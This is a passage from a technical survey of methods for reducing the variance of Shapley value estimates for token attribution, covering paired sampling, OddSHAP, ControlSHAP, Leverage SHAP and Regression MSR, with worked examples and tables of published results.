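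In the running game, the residuals of the complementary pairs are −4 for {1} and −6 for {2, 3}; −4 for {2} and −6 for {1, 3}; and −2 for {3} and −4 for {1, 2}. All six are negative because the 6 points of the three-way interaction appear only when all three tokens are present. The odd part is ±1 in every pair, and the even parts are −5, −5 and −3. The mean square is 1 for the odd part and 19.7 for the even part, so pairing reduces the variance by a factor of about 10. In three-token parity the residual is entirely odd, so pairing doubles the variance, as reversal does.

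For the running game padded with 125 irrelevant tokens, the formulas give these variances, multiplied by the number of calls as in the earlier comparison:

| Method | Token 1 | Each irrelevant token | Average over 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent walks | 2,560 | 0 | 48 |
| Orders and their reverses | 512 | 0 | 12 |
| KernelSHAP, single coalitions | 205 | 111 | 113 |
| KernelSHAP, complementary pairs | 18 | 11 | 11 |

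Pairing takes KernelSHAP from the worst average in the table to the best. For token 1, its variance is 28 times lower than that of reversed orders, which gives a standard error of 0.04 instead of 0.23 with 10,000 calls. The estimates for the irrelevant tokens still contain some noise. Unlike Stratified SVARM's, KernelSHAP's figures would stay the same if every irrelevant token added or subtracted 1 on its own, because the additive fit absorbs such effects. The figures assume a sample much larger than the number of tokens. With fewer than 127 pairs, the regression has no unique solution.

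Mayer and Wüthrich got a similar result in a small simulation that compared paired KernelSHAP with reversed orders on a ten-player game. Reversed orders were clearly more accurate for the same number of samples, but each of their samples took 20 calls, compared with two for a pair of coalitions. Once they adjusted for this, KernelSHAP was more accurate.

### Fitting the odd interactions

After pairing and the additive fit, the remaining error comes from the odd residual, which consists of interactions. Including the important interactions in the regression would reduce the error further. But a product such as x₁x₂x₃ has both an odd and an even part, so a model made of products can't leave out the even part.

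OddSHAP, the method that Fumagalli and colleagues built on their theorem, therefore uses Fourier terms. For a group T of tokens, the term χ_T(S) is 1 if S contains an even number of the tokens in T and −1 if it contains an odd number. If T has an odd number of tokens, switching to the complement always changes this parity, so the term is an odd function. If T has an even number, the term is even. The running game becomes

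v = 3.25 − 2.75χ₁ − 2.25χ₂ − 0.75χ₃ + 1.75χ₁₂ + 0.75χ₁₃ + 0.75χ₂₃ − 0.75χ₁₂₃

The constant and the three two-token terms are even, so OddSHAP can ignore them when computing Shapley values. For each token, it divides the coefficient of every odd term containing that token by the number of tokens in the term, adds the results and multiplies the sum by −2. For token 1, this gives −2 × (−2.75 − 0.75/3) = 6.

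A text of 128 tokens has 341,376 possible three-token terms alone, so the method has to choose:

1. Draw m coalitions in complementary pairs and evaluate them.
2. Fit an ensemble of decision trees that predicts the value of a coalition from its members. Convert the trees into Fourier terms and select the odd interactions with the largest coefficients.
3. Fit the odd part of v by weighted least squares, using the single-token terms and the selected interactions, and compute the Shapley values from the coefficients.

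The trees only determine which terms enter the regression, which fits the coefficients to the measured values. A poor choice of terms therefore makes the estimate less accurate but doesn't stop it from converging to the true Shapley values. The two odd values in each pair differ only in sign, so the regression needs m/2 rows.

By default, OddSHAP allows one term for every ten calls. With 128 tokens and 2,000 calls, this gives 200 terms, of which 128 go to single tokens and 72 to interactions. With fewer than 1,280 calls, there are too few terms to cover the single tokens, so the method returns the Shapley values of the tree ensemble instead. A long prompt therefore requires a fairly large number of calls before OddSHAP uses the odd regression.

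Fumagalli and colleagues tested it on eight value functions, with 30 predictions for each. One used a sentiment classifier on 14-token review excerpts, one used an image classifier with 16 patches, and the other six used tree models with 15 to 101 features. With 10,000 calls and about 1,000 terms, the MSE was at least 6 times lower than for the same regression without interactions, and 62 times lower on breast cancer data. With one term for every two calls, the regression began to overfit and lost part of the gain. Limiting the trees to fewer than five levels also made the selection worse.

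A separate test, again with 10,000 calls, compared paired and unpaired sampling, each with odd interactions only and with even interactions allowed as well. Paired sampling with odd interactions only had the lowest error. Allowing even interactions made paired sampling slightly worse, because they took up places in the model without affecting the Shapley values. Both unpaired versions had higher errors, and the one with odd interactions only had the highest, because without pairing the even part of v stays in the data and a model made only of odd terms can't fit it. The order was the same with 5,000 and 20,000 calls.

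This is good evidence for pairing, though for text it comes from a very small problem, in which 10,000 calls cover 61% of all coalitions of a 14-token review. Fumagalli and colleagues say that pairing is not guaranteed to beat unpaired sampling, since it halves the number of independent observations. They also found that interactions beyond order five contributed almost nothing to the value functions of the tree models, but contributed substantially to those of the sentiment and image classifiers. Text classifiers may therefore have a larger odd residual, spread over more terms, than the tabular models for which OddSHAP worked best.

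### When pairing makes an unbiased estimator worse

Unbiased estimators work without a fitted model, and for them pairing can increase the error even when v is perfectly additive. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, give the exact condition. Their notation for the value function is U. The estimator draws a size s between 1 and n − 1 with probability qₛ, and then a random coalition S of that size. For each token it averages

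U(S) / (s qₛ) if the token is in S, and −U(S) / ((n − s) qₛ) if it is not

and finally adds an equal share of the total, (U(N) − U(∅))/n. This is a form of maximum sample reuse, and unbiased KernelSHAP is a special case.

For the same number of calls, pairing lowers the MSE if and only if

n D E[U(S) U(N \ S)] + ‖φ′‖² > 0

The symbols have these meanings:

- n is the number of players.
- D is the sum of 1/(qₛ s (n − s)) over all sizes from 1 to n − 1. It depends only on how often the estimator draws each size.
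- E[U(S) U(N \ S)] is the average product of a coalition's value and its complement's value. With qₛ proportional to 1/√(s(n − s)), the choice that Li and colleagues recommend, it is the average over the coalitions as the estimator draws them. Other choices need a reweighted average.
- φ′ is the vector that the random samples have to estimate. It contains each token's Shapley value minus the equal share, and ‖φ′‖² is the sum of the squares.

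In the running game, both sizes have probability 1/2 and D is 2. The three pairs have products of 2, 2 and 0, so the average is 4/3. The equal share is 13/3, and ‖φ′‖² is 8.7. The expression is 3 × 2 × 4/3 + 8.7 = 16.7. Pairing therefore lowers the MSE, summed over the three tokens, from 50.3/B to 33.7/B with B calls.

Subtracting 2.17, the mean of the six sampled values, from the value of every coalition leaves the Shapley values unchanged but lowers the average product from 1.33 to −3.36 and the whole expression to −11.5. Pairing should now give a higher MSE than sampling single coalitions, and it does. The MSE for single coalitions falls to 22.2/B, while for pairs it remains 33.7/B because a constant cancels in the difference between a coalition and its complement. Most of pairing's earlier benefit came from removing a constant that a simple subtraction also removes from independent samples.

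If U never changes sign, as with a classifier's probability, every product is positive or zero, so pairing improves on the raw values. But the better comparison is with values that have their mean subtracted. Adalina, the estimator that gave the paper its name, estimates this mean from the same samples and subtracts it. For Shapley values, Li and colleagues prove that estimating the mean adds an error term that shrinks with the square of the number of calls. Running Adalina on complementary pairs brings no further benefit, because each pair already cancels the subtracted mean.

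Their experiment used decision trees trained on tabular data, for which exact Shapley values are available. In one group the value function was always positive, and in the other it could take either sign. They ran unbiased KernelSHAP with several sampling distributions, each with and without pairing, and averaged over 10 random seeds. Pairing improved the estimates for the positive value functions. It could make the estimates worse for the others, and the condition correctly predicted when it would.

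This is consistent with the results for least squares. The product U(S) U(N \ S) equals the square of the even part minus the square of the odd part, so the condition again compares the two. For an unbiased estimator, the odd part includes everything that tokens add on their own, which in many texts is most of that part. KernelSHAP's fit removes these additive effects, so only the residual r causes error. Replacing U with r in the condition makes φ′ zero, so the condition becomes that the even residual must exceed the odd one. Mayer and Wüthrich's formulas lead to the same criterion. Subtracting a constant from v can't change whether it holds, because the constant drops out of the residual.

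For an additive text, pairing exactly doubles the MSE of the unbiased estimator once the mean is subtracted, while KernelSHAP is exact with or without pairing, given enough samples.

In the running game, KernelSHAP has a lower large-sample MSE than the unbiased estimator only when sampling is paired. Without pairing, its MSE is 124/B, more than double that of the unbiased estimator, because all the residuals are negative and their common part adds error. With pairing, it is 12/B, lower than any version of the unbiased estimator here. Covert and Lee's preference for the original KernelSHAP is therefore safer to follow with paired sampling.

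### Which coalitions to draw and how to weight them

KernelSHAP draws very small and very large coalitions most often. For a 128-token text, 43% of its draws have at most five tokens present or at most five absent. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2025) proposes Leverage SHAP, which draws all coalition sizes equally often and corrects for this in the regression weights. It bases this distribution on leverage scores, which measure how strongly each observation can influence a regression. A coalition with about half the tokens present has a low weight in KernelSHAP's regression, but it distinguishes better between tokens because it splits them about evenly. The two effects cancel exactly, so the leverage scores of the coalitions of each size add up to the same total.

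In the padded running game, this change lowers the average figure for paired KernelSHAP from 11 to 6. The gain comes from the irrelevant tokens, while the figure for token 1 rises from 18 to 20, so the change doesn't help someone here who cares only about the few most important tokens. On the 14-token reviews, where Fumagalli and colleagues gave each method 1,440 calls, Leverage SHAP had about an eighth of the MSE of permutation sampling.

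Leverage SHAP also samples without replacement, so it never evaluates the same coalition twice. This matters most for short texts. If a program drew 720 pairs with replacement for a 14-token review, choosing all coalition sizes equally often, about a quarter of the pairs would be repeats. For a 128-token text, KernelSHAP's original distribution would produce about 9% repeats in 1,000 pairs, and nearly all of these would pair a single token with the rest of the text. Choosing all sizes equally often would produce hardly any repeats for a text of that length.

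A program can store the value of each coalition to avoid evaluating it again, but when sampling with replacement, repeats still affect the regression, because a coalition drawn three times counts three times. Suppose that in the running game a program draws the pair {1} and {2, 3} twice and the other two pairs once each. It has evaluated all eight coalitions, including the empty and the full one, and could compute the exact Shapley values of 6, 5 and 2. With the counts as weights, the regression returns 6.4, 4.8 and 1.8 instead.

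*Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (Olsen and Jullum, 2026) replaces such random counts with deterministic weights. Simply giving each sampled coalition its original KernelSHAP weight would not work, because coalitions with a high weight are also the ones most likely to be in the sample, so they would count too much. A suitable weight for a pair with probability p in L draws is

L p / (1 − (1 − p)ᴸ)

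which is the average number of times the pair comes up, given that it comes up at all. In 1,000 draws for a 128-token text, 23% of the single-token pairs never appear, 34% appear once, 25% twice and the rest more often. Those that do appear would all get a weight of 1.9 instead of anything from 1 upwards. Pairs with at least two tokens on each side make up 81% of the draws and almost never repeat, so their weights stay close to 1 either way.

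## ControlSHAP and control variates known in advance

Pairing cancels part of the sampling error without using any knowledge of the value function v, whereas a control variate requires a second function that behaves roughly like v and whose Shapley values we can calculate exactly. The sampler runs both functions on the same orders. If the resulting estimate of a token's Shapley value is too high for the second function, it is probably too high for v as well, and the sampler can subtract a correction.

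### The correction and its best size

Let Â be the estimate of a token's Shapley value in v. Let B̂ be the estimate for the control from the same orders, and B the control's exact value. The corrected estimate is

Ã = Â − c(B̂ − B)

The difference B̂ − B averages to zero, so Ã is unbiased for any fixed coefficient c. Its variance is

Var(Ã) = Var(Â) − 2c Cov(Â, B̂) + c² Var(B̂)

As a function of c this is a parabola, with its lowest point at c = Cov(Â, B̂) / Var(B̂). Putting that coefficient back in leaves

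Var(Ã) = (1 − ρ²) Var(Â)

where ρ is the correlation between Â and B̂. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, which is equivalent to making five times as many calls. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 75%, equivalent to a third more calls.

In the running game, suppose we know everything about v except the three-way term. The control is then w = 2x₁ + x₂ + 4x₁x₂, in which token 1 has a Shapley value of 2 + 4/2 = 4. For token 1, the six orders give:

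| Order | Adds in v | Adds in w | Corrected, c = 1 | Corrected, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 12 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 12 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Mean | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Variance | 20 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

With a coefficient of 1, the correction removes the variance from 4x₁x₂ and leaves a variance of 8 from the three-way term. The best coefficient is 2, the covariance of 8 divided by the variance of w's contributions, which is 4. It reduces the remaining variance to 4. A coefficient above 1 helps because the three-way bonus also requires token 2 to arrive before token 1, so w predicts part of it. The correction doesn't reduce the variance for token 3, because token 3 adds 0 to w in every order.

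A badly chosen coefficient can increase the variance. In three-token parity, the terms up to order two have zero covariance with the true contributions, so the best coefficient is 0. A coefficient of 1 would raise the variance from 0.89 to 3.56.

Li and colleagues use the simplest control variate of this kind, subtracting a constant from every coalition's value. Their control is a constant game, in which every Shapley value is zero.

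### A Taylor expansion as the control

Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, propose ControlSHAP, a method that provides a control variate for any model with derivatives. It approximates the model by a Taylor expansion around the input to be explained. A first-order expansion uses only the gradient, which gives the model's slope with respect to each feature. A second-order expansion adds the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how each slope varies as the features change.

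Which expansion ControlSHAP uses depends on how the value function fills in absent features. The usual choice is to draw their values without regard to the features that are present, which treats the features as independent. In that case the control is the second-order expansion, and feature j has the Shapley value

φⱼ = gⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ) − ½ Σₖ hⱼₖ(xⱼ − μⱼ)(xₖ − μₖ) − ½ Σₖ hⱼₖσⱼₖ

where gⱼ and hⱼₖ are the first and second derivatives at the input x, μ is the mean of the features and σⱼₖ their covariance. For a text with a fixed filler, μ is the filler and the covariances are zero.

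The formula for v in the running game also accepts fractions, so we can differentiate it. At the full text, the slopes are 12, 11 and 6. The second derivative is 10 for tokens 1 and 2, and 6 for each of the other two pairs. The control is the second-order expansion around the full text, so it gives token 1 a Shapley value of 12 − ½(10 + 6) = 4. The true value is 6, but this difference doesn't matter because the variance reduction depends only on the correlation. With the best coefficient, 0.64, this control leaves a variance of 2.2 for token 1, while the earlier control, w, which expands around the empty text, left a variance of 4.

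A first-order expansion would not reduce the variance here. In a linear function, feature j adds gⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ) to every coalition, so any single ordering gives the feature's exact Shapley value. B̂ therefore always equals B, and the correction is always zero.

That changes if the value function respects correlations between features. Goldwasser and Hooker's second version models the features as jointly normal and fills in absent ones from their distribution given the present ones. For example, suppose the model is x₁ + x₂, both features have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, and the input to be explained is x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1. With only feature 1 present, the expected value of feature 2 is 1, so the coalition is worth 3. With only feature 2 present, the coalition is worth 1.5. The full input is worth 3, so feature 1 adds 3 if it comes first and 1.5 if it comes second. A linear model's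 contributions now vary with the order, so the first-order expansion can serve as the control.

Its exact Shapley values require an average of certain matrices over all orders of the features. These matrices depend on the covariances of the data but not on the input, so a program can estimate them once and reuse them for every explanation. Any remaining error in B carries over to the corrected estimate, multiplied by c, and sampling more orders for a particular input won't remove it.

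### Estimating the coefficient

The covariance of Â and B̂ is not known in advance, so under permutation sampling ControlSHAP estimates it from the sampled contributions to v and to the control. Using the same samples for the coefficient and the correction introduces a small bias and some extra variance. If the contributions are roughly normal, the variance is multiplied by (m − 2)/(m − 3), where m is the number of sampled orders. With 2,000 calls for a 128-token text, m is about 16 and the variance rises by 8%.

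If each token has its own coefficient, the estimates also no longer add up to v(full) − v(empty). With the expansion around the full text, the best coefficients in the running game are 0.64 for tokens 1 and 2 and 0.5 for token 3. A common coefficient of 0.61 would preserve the sum and raise the total variance over the three tokens only from 6.4 to 6.7.

For KernelSHAP the estimate comes from a regression, so the covariance is harder to obtain. Goldwasser and Hooker tried three ways:

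- Bootstrapping draws many new samples, with replacement, from the coalitions already evaluated and refits the regression each time.
- The least-squares method measures how much the value of each coalition varies with the random fill-ins and calculates the effect on the coefficients.
- Grouping splits the coalitions into 20 groups and compares the estimates from each.

Grouping was unreliable and sometimes made the corrected estimates more variable than the original ones. Bootstrapping and least squares gave nearly the same results, and the experiments use least squares because it takes less computation. For text, only bootstrapping works, because a coalition with a fixed filler has the same value every time and least squares would find no variance. Goldwasser and Hooker argue that the variance from the choice of coalitions is small because KernelSHAP has little bias, but an estimator with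 little bias can still vary a great deal from run to run. In the running game, all of KernelSHAP's variance comes from the choice of coalitions.

### Results on tabular data

Goldwasser and Hooker posted the first version of their paper in October 2023 and revised it in April 2024, and no one seems to have tested the method independently since. Their experiments use one simulated dataset with ten features and four public datasets with about 20 features on average. The public datasets cover bank marketing, breast cancer, census incomes and German credit. They explained 40 predictions for each dataset and model, repeating every estimate 50 times with 1,000 coalitions. Their neural network had one hidden layer of 50 units.

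The table gives the reduction in variance under permutation sampling. Each figure is a median over the five features with the largest Shapley values, averaged over the 40 predictions.

| Model and treatment of features | Simulated | Bank | Breast cancer | Census | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, independent | 10% | 76% | 75% | 33% | 83% |
| Logistic regression, correlated | 59% | 67% | 92% | 71% | 85% |
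| Neural network, independent | 9% | 8% | 76% | 4% | 55% |
| Neural network, correlated | 58% | 58% | 92% | 61% | 84% |
| Random forest, independent | 31% | 18% | 19% | 4% | 15% |
| Random forest, correlated | 56% | 6% | 22% | 2% | 24% |

With KernelSHAP, the reductions ranged from 94% down to −1%, the last for the neural network on census data with independent features.

The rows for independent features are the closest to text, since a filler token doesn't depend on the tokens that remain. For the neural network, three of these five figures are below 10%. An 8% reduction in variance corresponds to a correlation of only 0.28 and is equivalent to making 9% more calls. Goldwasser and Hooker suspect that steep gradients and Hessians make the quadratic approximation of a network unreliable far from the input. Random forests have no useful derivatives because their output changes in steps. ControlSHAP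 instead uses differences over large changes in the features, typically one standard deviation, but the resulting smooth function doesn't follow the steps closely.

ControlSHAP also made feature rankings more stable. Goldwasser and Hooker measured this by adding up how many places each feature moved between two runs. For the neural network on the credit data, using KernelSHAP with correlated features, the total fell from about 60 places to about 20. Across the experiments, ranking changes fell by roughly the same proportion as the typical error. With permutation sampling on the same data and model, for example, variance fell by 84%, which makes the typical error 60% smaller, and ranking changes fell by 61%.

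The samples used to compute the coefficient can also be used to estimate ρ, and therefore the variance reduction. Goldwasser and Hooker found that these predicted reductions closely matched the measured ones, so a user can tell from a single run whether the control variate is working.

### Why reversed pairs leave a second-order control nothing to do

Goldwasser and Hooker write that combining ControlSHAP with better ways of choosing coalitions, including those of Mitchell and colleagues and of Covert and Lee, brings an added benefit. For a text with a fixed filler, a second-order control adds no benefit when each order is paired with its reverse. The control has no interactions above order two, so each pair gives its exact Shapley value, and B̂ equals B. The correction c(B̂ − B) is therefore zero for any c, and Ã equals Â.

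In the running game, token 1 adds 2 or 6 to w in any single order, but averages 4 over every pair. For this token, the control alone leaves 20% of the variance, and so does pairing alone. Using both still leaves 20%, rather than the 4% that would remain if the gains multiplied, because the control no longer varies once the orders are paired.

Mayer and Wüthrich's exactness result implies the same for paired KernelSHAP once the sample determines its coefficients. The experiments in *PolySHAP* (2026) are consistent with this, since adding all two-way interactions to KernelSHAP's regression lowered the error only when the samples were not paired.

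A second-order control can still be the better choice if it replaces pairing. The variance of a token's contributions is the sum of an even part, which is the variance of the pair averages, and an odd part, which changes sign when the order is reversed. For token 1 the even part is 2 and the odd part is 18. In a second-order control, every deviation from the mean changes sign on reversal, so the control can only predict the odd part. With m independent orders, the best possible second-order control therefore leaves

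even part / m

while pairing removes the whole odd part but has only m/2 independent samples, which leaves

2 × even part / m

So pairing leaves at most twice the variance of the best second-order control, and it needs no derivatives. In the running example, pairing leaves a variance equivalent to 4 per order, the expansion around the full text leaves 2.2, and no second-order control can get below 2.

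The proof doesn't cover two situations. The first is random fill-ins, where part of the sampling error comes from the values drawn for absent features. ControlSHAP evaluates the expansion on the same draws as the model, so it can correct this error even on reversed pairs. Some of the reductions in the table above may come from this correction, which doesn't apply to a text with a fixed filler. The second is correlated features, where even a linear model can produce interactions among three or more features, so pairing is no longer exact for the control.

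### Taylor expansions of a text

No published test of ControlSHAP on text seems to exist, so its usefulness there can only be inferred. The main worry is that a Taylor expansion describes the model near the full text, but a random coalition lacks half the tokens on average and may be too far from the full text for the expansion to be accurate.

The nearest evidence comes from *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026), which examines how much each token in a model's written reasoning contributes to its answer. The test scaled down the internal representation of one token at one layer and compared the change in the answer's log-likelihood with the first-order prediction. On eight solutions to school maths problems by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median change stayed within about 10% of the prediction, but this covered only the quarter of token and layer combinations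 with the largest effects. The result is encouraging for small changes. However, removing 64 tokens from the input creates 2,016 pairs of absent tokens that could interact, and the test did not measure such interactions.

An inaccurate expansion can still make a good control, because the coefficient corrects its scale. Suppose that 128 equally important tokens together raise a classifier's log-odds from 0 to 5, which raises its probability from 50% to 99.3%. The second-order expansion around the full text predicts 88% for the empty text instead of 50%. But it correctly predicts that a token adds more when few others are present, and the contributions it predicts have a correlation of about 0.97 with the true ones. With the best coefficient, about 8.5, the control leaves 7% of the variance.

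If the same tokens instead raise the log-odds from −5 to 5, a token adds most in the middle of the order and equally little at both ends. In the expansion, its contribution changes linearly from the first position to the last, so the correlation is zero and the control variate removes no variance. Reversed pairs double the variance, because a token adds the same amount in both orders. Using the log-odds as the value function would remove all the variance in both examples.

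The derivatives also take more computation than they do for a table with 20 columns. Letting each token's input vector move continuously from the filler to its own value gives 128 slopes and a 128-by-128 Hessian. Backpropagation computes the slopes in one pass, but the full Hessian takes about 128 more, each requiring as much computation as several model calls, which would use up a good part of a budget of 2,000 calls. Backpropagation also requires access to the model's weights, which commercial services usually don't give. Measuring the effects by deleting tokens avoids derivatives but takes 128 calls for the single tokens and 8,128 for all pairs. A control fitted to the sampled coalitions, like the one Witter and colleagues use, needs neither derivatives nor these extra calls.

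### A closed-form control for energy use

According to *Variance Reduction Techniques*, a textbook chapter on simulation, the largest gains come from using what is particular to a problem instead of applying a general method. For example, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, divide the energy used by a language-model server among the requests it handles together. The players are the requests, and the value of a coalition is the energy the graphics cards would use to serve only those requests.

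The server reads the model's weights once per step, however many requests are in progress. Luo and colleagues found by measurement that each step uses a fixed shared amount of energy plus an amount for each request. The Shapley value therefore assigns each request its own energy plus an equal share of the fixed energy in each step it takes part in. If the fixed energy is 6 joules per step, and request A runs during two of request B's four steps, A is assigned 3 + 3 = 6 joules of it and B is assigned 3 + 3 + 6 + 6 = 18.

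This is exact if all requests start together. If they arrive over time, removing one changes when the others run, so the server's log no longer shows which steps a smaller group would have taken. Luo and colleagues reconstruct those steps by replaying the scheduler on an ordinary processor. For windows of 16 to 128 requests there are too many coalitions to replay, so they sample orders. In each order they calculate what a request adds in the replay and what it would add according to the log. The estimate is

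closed-form value + average of (contribution in the replay − contribution in the log)

This is a control variate with a coefficient of 1. Sampling only has to estimate the effect of the changed schedule, which is usually small.

On a single server, Luo and colleagues needed between 1 and 2,446 pairs of orders to bring the total error within 1% of the energy of its limit, 4.3 to 870 times fewer than without the control. The number of pairs needed is proportional to the variance, so the control reduced the variance to between 0.1% and 23% of its original value.

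These gains are in addition to those from pairing, assuming the pairs are orders and their reverses, as in the paper's measurements on graphics cards. They are consistent with the proof above because this control is not a second-order game. The first request to join a step adds the whole shared energy and the others add nothing, which is an interaction among all the requests in the step. For a single step with 30 requests, reversal would leave 97% of the variance for the control to reduce.

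Luo and colleagues also correct their reference values in this way. The reference comes from sampled orders measured on real hardware, and it is still noisy even with up to 51,008 runs for one batch. They subtract the error that their own energy model shows on the same orders. This adjustment averages to zero whether or not the energy model is right, so it doesn't bias the reference towards the method being judged against it.

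The control helped little once Luo and colleagues spread the requests over two servers. A router sends each new request to the less busy server, so removing one request can redirect many later ones. Between 41% and 50% of pairs of requests changed whether they shared a server, and contributions calculated from the log no longer tracked those in the replay. On one window of 128 requests, 3,000 pairs of orders took 87 minutes of processor time and still left an error of 6.4%, compared with 5.8% for unlimited sampling.

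## Surrogates learned from the samples themselves

ControlSHAP needs a model's derivatives, and the closed form for energy use needs knowledge of how a server works. Neither is available for most text models, but every sampler has already evaluated v on some coalitions. Witter and colleagues' Regression MSR fits a surrogate to these values, which is a simpler function f that approximates v and whose Shapley values can be computed exactly. Sampling then only has to estimate the Shapley values of the difference v − f.

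### Estimating the residual

Shapley values add up across games, so φᵢ(v) = φᵢ(f) + φᵢ(v − f). Regression MSR computes the first term exactly and estimates the second by maximum sample reuse, which gives

φᵢ(f) + average over the draws of [v(S) − f(S)] × wᵢ(S) / D(S)

with the same weights wᵢ(S) and drawing probabilities D(S) as in the first section. For a fixed f, one draw has the variance

Σ over all S of wᵢ(S)² [v(S) − f(S)]² / D(S) − φᵢ(v − f)²

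Plain maximum sample reuse has v(S)² in place of the squared residual. In the terms of the previous section, f is a control variate with a coefficient of 1.

In the running game, the variance of one draw for token 1 was 131 when all eight coalitions were equally likely. Suppose the surrogate includes every term except the three-way one, so f = 2x₁ + x₂ + 4x₁x₂. The residual is then 6 for the full text and 0 for every other coalition. A draw of the full text enters the average as 8 × 1/3 × 6 = 16 and all other draws enter as 0, so the variance is 28. Adding 10 to the value of every coalition raised the original variance to 904, but a surrogate with an intercept fits the added 10, so the variance stays at 28.

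The surrogate can be any kind of function with computable Shapley values. Witter and colleagues use linear functions and ensembles of decision trees, which they fit with the program XGBoost. A tree that predicts coalition values asks at each branch whether some token is present. Each leaf therefore has a list of a tokens that must be present and b tokens that must be absent. If the leaf has value ℓ, every token on the first list gets

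ℓ × (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!

because this fraction of all orders has the token arriving after the rest of the first list and before the whole second list. Every token on the second list gets −ℓ × a!(b − 1)!/(a + b)!. A leaf worth 7 that requires tokens 1 and 2 but not token 3 gives 7/6 to each of tokens 1 and 2 and −7/3 to token 3. Adding up all leaves of all trees gives the Shapley values of f without any model calls. Tokens that a path never mentions get nothing from it, so the length of the text matters little.

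### Fitting and correcting on different samples

The estimate is unbiased for any f chosen independently of the draws, but here f is fitted to those draws. A surrogate fits its training data better than it fits other coalitions, so the residuals on the training data are too small and the correction is too weak.

In an extreme case, the surrogate stores the exact value of every coalition in its training data and returns 0 for all others. A program draws four of the eight coalitions in the running game at random, fits this surrogate to them and corrects it on the same four. All four residuals are zero, so the correction is zero and the estimate is φ(f). Each coalition is in the sample half the time, so over many runs the estimate for token 1 averages 3 instead of 6.

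Cross-fitting removes this bias. The program splits the sample into k parts, trains a surrogate on all parts but one, and corrects it on the part left out. It does this k times, leaving out a different part each time, and averages the k results. No surrogate is trained on the coalitions used to correct it, so the argument for a fixed f applies to each of the k estimates and therefore to their average. Witter and colleagues use k = 10. The number of model calls stays the same, but the program fits ten surrogates instead of one.

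The estimate can be biased if the program never draws the same coalition twice. In the example, each surrogate now trains on two coalitions, and the other two provide the correction. If those two represent all eight coalitions, the estimate for token 1 averages 7.5, which is too high. The surrogate was never fitted to those two, so its residuals on them are larger than the average over all eight. Witter and colleagues therefore count the residuals on the training coalitions exactly and use the held-out ones to represent only the six coalitions outside the training data, which brings the average to 6.

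Cross-fitting clearly reduces error for trees. Witter and colleagues compared results with and without it on 112 combinations of a dataset and a weighting scheme, such as Shapley or Banzhaf values. At 40 calls per player, cross-fitting had the lower error in 90 of them, and the error without it was typically 1.8 times as large. Excluding the model calls, cross-fitting took 2.6 to 9.9 times as long to run, which hardly matters if each call runs a large language model.

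### Why the linear version is Leverage SHAP

For a linear surrogate, cross-fitting had a lower error than fitting and correcting on the same samples in 53 of the 112 combinations, so the two versions are about equally good. With Shapley weights, the same-sample version gives exactly the same estimate as Leverage SHAP, the version of KernelSHAP that draws all coalition sizes equally often.

The reason is that least squares has already made the correction zero. For a coalition of size s, the Shapley weight of token i is

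wᵢ(S) = cₛ × (xᵢ − s/n)

where cₛ depends only on the size. In the three-token game, c₁ is 1/2, which gives a weight of 1/3 to the token in a single-token coalition and −1/6 to the other two. A least-squares fit whose coefficients must add up to v(full) − v(empty) reaches its minimum when, for every token,

Σ over the sample of (regression weight) × (residual) × (xᵢ − s/n) = 0

Otherwise, moving some credit from one token to another would reduce the squared error. Leverage SHAP's regression weights each coalition by cₛ divided by the probability of drawing it, so the left side is exactly the correction that Regression MSR would add.

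In the section on KernelSHAP, the four calls on coalitions {1}, {2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} gave estimates of 7, 6 and 0 for tokens 1, 2 and 3, whose true Shapley values are 6, 5 and 2. This fit is 5 too high for each of the four coalitions. Their Shapley weights for token 1 are 1/3, −1/6, −1/3 and 1/6, which sum to 0, so the correction is −5 × 0 = 0. The corrections for tokens 2 and 3 are also 0, so a correction computed on the training data can't reveal the errors in these estimates.

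Cross-fitting makes the linear version unbiased but not more accurate. Its average error across eight datasets was 17% higher than Leverage SHAP's, though its error was lower on three of them. A linear function has only one coefficient per player, so it can't overfit much, and the bias is small to begin with. Training on only nine tenths of the data probably reduces accuracy about as much as removing that bias improves it.

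### Results on eight tabular datasets

Witter and colleagues tested Regression MSR on the same eight datasets as in the first section, which have 12 to 101 features. For the four with fewer than 30 features they explained a neural network and computed the exact Shapley values from all coalitions. For the larger four they explained a random forest, an average of many decision trees, whose exact values follow from its leaves. The budgets were 10n, 20n, 40n and so on up to 640n calls, where n is the number of features. This table gives the mean squared error relative to the squared size of the true values at 40n calls, in hundred-thousandths:

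| Dataset | Features | Permutation SHAP | KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP | Regression MSR, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes) | 12 | 426 | 157 | 54 | 1.7 |
| Forest fires | 13 | 23 | 7.0 | 7.9 | 2.9 |
| Real estate | 15 | 0.0020 | 0.0023 | 0.0013 | 0.0020 |
| Bike sharing | 16 | 587 | 281 | 191 | 62 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 107 | 230 | 97 | 31 |
| Independent (artificial) | 60 | 27 | 15 | 7.9 | 7.1 |
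| NHANES (health survey) | 79 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.93 | 0.0033 |
| Communities (crime rates) | 101 | 10 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| Mean | | 148 | 88 | 46 | 13.5 |

On average, the tree version's error was 11 times lower than Permutation SHAP's, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. These averages mostly reflect Adult, bike sharing and breast cancer, the three datasets with the largest errors. Compared with Leverage SHAP, the error was 279 times lower on the health survey, hardly lower on the artificial data and 1.5 times higher on the real estate data. Trees have an advantage on the four larger datasets because the model being explained also consists of trees. But the tree version also did well on three of the four neural networks, so this advantage can't explain all of the gain.

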